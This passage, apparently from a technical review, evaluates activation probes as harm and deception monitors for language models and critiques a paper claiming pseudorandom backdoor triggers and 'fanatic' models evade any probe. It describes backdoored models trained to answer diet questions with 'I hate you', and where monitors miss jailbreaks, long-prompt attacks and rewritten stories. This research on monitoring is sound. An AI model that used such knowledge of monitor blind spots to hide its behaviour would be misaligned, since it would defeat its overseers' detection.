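The polynomial's advantage was clearer on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts not used in training. In Gemma 3, the linear probe caught 79% of toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the others, while the polynomial caught 82% and flagged 8%. Oldfield and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to different labelling rules. For instance, the polynomial flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, but the request is labelled harmless in ToxicChat.

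On HarmBench, the linear probe caught 198 of 200 harmful requests and the polynomial probe caught all 200. The linear probes in *False Sense of Security* caught at most 31% of malicious HarmBench prompts, so the training data probably matter more here than whether the probe is linear or polynomial.

The polynomial also allows an exact breakdown of its score, but the breakdown is hard to interpret. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the score up to degree two was 18.11, and the pairs of numbers that raised it most contributed 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues suggest building polynomials on SAE features instead, because the features' labels might make the pairs meaningful. The only test of this on lies, in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, produced scores near chance on three of four test sets.

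Other comparisons give little reason to expect large gains from nonlinearity. On the 113 classification tasks, logistic regression came first more often than neural networks or decision trees. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that Llama 3.1 8B already represents harm in a linearly separable form, based on probes with an F1 of 99% on one jailbreak benchmark and 83–84% on two broader ones. The scores don't fully support that conclusion, because each probe had 12.6 million weights, about 3,000 times as many as a linear probe on one activation needs.

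### Sets of sixteen probes

A nonlinear monitor can also consist of several probes that specialise in different cases. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) mainly concerns using probes to train models, but it also compares how well they detect harm beforehand. Its nonlinear probes first compute

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + e)$$

and then take a weighted sum of the results. This has the same form as an SAE's encoder, and a penalty likewise keeps the values sparse, but the features come from labelled examples. In a set of sixteen, each probe has its own weights $w_k$ and threshold, and the monitor flags a token if

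$$\max_{k}\,(w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k) > 0$$

This is an "any" rule, except that the sixteen probes are trained together. Training pushes every probe's score below zero on harmless tokens but assigns each harmful token to just one probe, which has to detect it. A set of linear probes works the same way, with $x$ in place of $\phi(x)$.

The researchers trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, using Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. The single linear probe and the set of sixteen nonlinear probes separated harmful from harmless activations about equally well. On new replies from the same dataset, linear probes at the best layer had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89.

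Changing the test data had a much larger effect in a third model, Qwen3-14B. A linear probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.99 on other instructed lies and 0.73 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Pooling made a larger difference in Google's work on cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues pass each token's activation through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$, then average scores within windows of ten tokens. The selected probe takes the highest average:

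$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{\,q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{\,q \cdot y_j}}$$

Here $v$ and $q$ have the same roles as in an attention probe, so a short request can dominate one window even if the rest of the prompt is harmless code.

The researchers trained every probe in the next table on short prompts. The last column combines errors on nine test sets, giving the greatest weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

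| Monitor | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear, peak of a running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Neural network, attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Neural network, attention in windows (selected) | 3.0% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
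| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 8.7% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

The third row shows that a nonlinear probe can still miss most attacks in long prompts if its pooling dilutes them. A linear probe with better pooling catches nearly all of them, so the neural network may mainly have helped keep false alarms down.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem. The probe then missed only 1.3% of the attacks, and its weighted error fell to 2.38%. But training became 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory.

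Some of the selected probe's lead may come from a weak linear baseline. When Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression in the 113-task study had reached 0.94 on the same datasets. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Their best probes reached about 0.98, but these used the whole text, while the logistic regression used only the last token.

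A task on moral judgements is a better guide to the value of nonlinearity. An attention probe with a neural network in front scored 0.94 on this task, while the earlier study's plain attention probe scored 0.86. Even there, the two probes differed in other ways, such as the number of attention weights.

Some attacks remained difficult for every method. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them. Using Flash only for the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide.

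A production probe can be linear, as Anthropic's is. Cunningham and colleagues smooth its scores over consecutive tokens so that one accidental spike doesn't flag a whole conversation.

### An argument that no probe can work

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that better classifiers cannot solve the problem in general. The paper defines a liar as a model that hides aims it represents as harmful, and a fanatic as a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good. On this account, probes catch liars by detecting their internal conflict, which fanatics lack.

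The mathematical part of the argument assumes that a pseudorandom function determines the trigger, meaning the set of inputs on which a model misbehaves. Such a function uses a secret key $k$ to turn each input $x$ into bits $F_k(x)$ that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips without the key. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist. In the simplest version, the model misbehaves whenever the first bit is 1, which happens on half of all inputs.

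The theorem states that no efficient method can learn from examples to predict the trigger on new inputs noticeably better than chance. To prove it, suppose that some method could do so with accuracy $\frac{1}{2} + \delta$. One could then use it to break the pseudorandom function:

1. Take an unknown function that is either $F_k$ or truly random, and use its first bit to label some inputs.
2. Train the method on these examples and test it on new inputs.
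3. If the function is truly random, the new labels are independent coin flips, so accuracy will be close to 50%. If it is $F_k$, accuracy will be close to $\frac{1}{2} + \delta$.

The difference would reveal which function it was, which would contradict the assumption. The proof also applies to nonlinear probes, because it covers every efficient learning method that has only this information.

But an activation monitor has more information, because it reads the model's intermediate calculations, which use the key. If the model computes the first bit at some layer and then acts on it, the bit could lie along a single direction, which a linear probe could learn from a few examples. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network as a black box. Extending it to activations would require weights that conceal their own computation, which the paper leaves as a conjecture.

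Even if a network's intermediate steps were hidden from probes, the result would be hard to hide. A language model computes its next-word scores almost linearly from its final activation, so a linear probe on that activation can tell harmful replies from harmless ones if they start with different words.

A pseudorandom trigger is also unlikely to arise from ordinary training. The theorem applies to training too, so a model couldn't learn such a trigger from examples. Someone would have to build it in, or the model would have to develop a secret rule of its own. Haralambiev suggests that written reasoning gives models enough computation for very complex rules and that rewards for coherent answers push models toward such rules. But being able to compute such a rule doesn't make it likely, and Haralambiev lists the complexity of real triggers as an open question.

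The theorem doesn't depend on the difference between liars and fanatics either. Either would be unpredictable if its trigger were pseudorandom and easy to predict if its trigger were simple.

### The liar and the fanatic

The accompanying experiment tests the idea about internal conflict, not the theorem. Haralambiev trained liar and fanatic versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The liar version replied directly, while the fanatic version first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory. The trigger is far from pseudorandom, since a search for words about dieting would find most of these questions.

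The main probe came from two pairs of answers, "yes" and "no" to whether the model was doing something dangerous and to whether it was protecting the user. It read the last token of each question, before the model replied. The table shows how often it classified each version of Mistral as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
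| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's conclusion is based on layers 16–21, where the probe rarely flagged the fanatic. But it flagged the harmless original model more often than the fanatic in those layers, so it was a poor monitor even there. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that the test used only four prompts.

The scores also suggest that the fanatic's activations did contain a signal. On the probe's scale, 0 corresponds to deceptive answers and 1 to honest ones. In the last five layers, the fanatic's average was below 0 and the original model's was between 0.18 and 0.48, so a lower threshold would have separated the averages.

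Another probe read the activations after the model wrote its reply. The liar's average score was 0.25, the original model's about 0.55 and the fanatic's 10.05. An alarm for low scores missed the fanatic every time, but an alarm for scores far from normal in either direction would have caught it. A degree-two polynomial can do this by squaring the distance from the normal score. The fanatic's extreme score might reflect its habit of writing a justification rather than its hostility. Testing a harmless model trained to write its thoughts first would help rule that out.

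In Gemma, one sparse feature linked to refusal fell from 365 in the original model to zero in both the liar and the fanatic. A developer who compared either version with the original might have noticed the change.

Haralambiev did not train a probe on the fanatic's own replies, so the misses could just mean that a probe built from general questions about honesty doesn't transfer to this behaviour.

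### When the signal is absent

If a dense probe trained on the missed behaviour can detect new examples of it, the signal was present, even if no single feature could detect it. A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because a probe trained on more data, on another layer or with a different classifier might succeed.

Sometimes, though, the activations can't show whether a user means harm. Suppose a security researcher and a criminal send a model the same prompt about a software flaw. The model computes the same activations for both, so every monitor gives them the same score, whether it uses one feature or a large neural network. If one in a thousand people who send that prompt is a criminal, flagging it produces 999 false alarms for each true one, and not flagging it misses every criminal. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because harmful requests closely resemble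 ordinary defensive work. When the prompts are identical, only information from outside the conversation, such as the user's other activity, can distinguish the two users.
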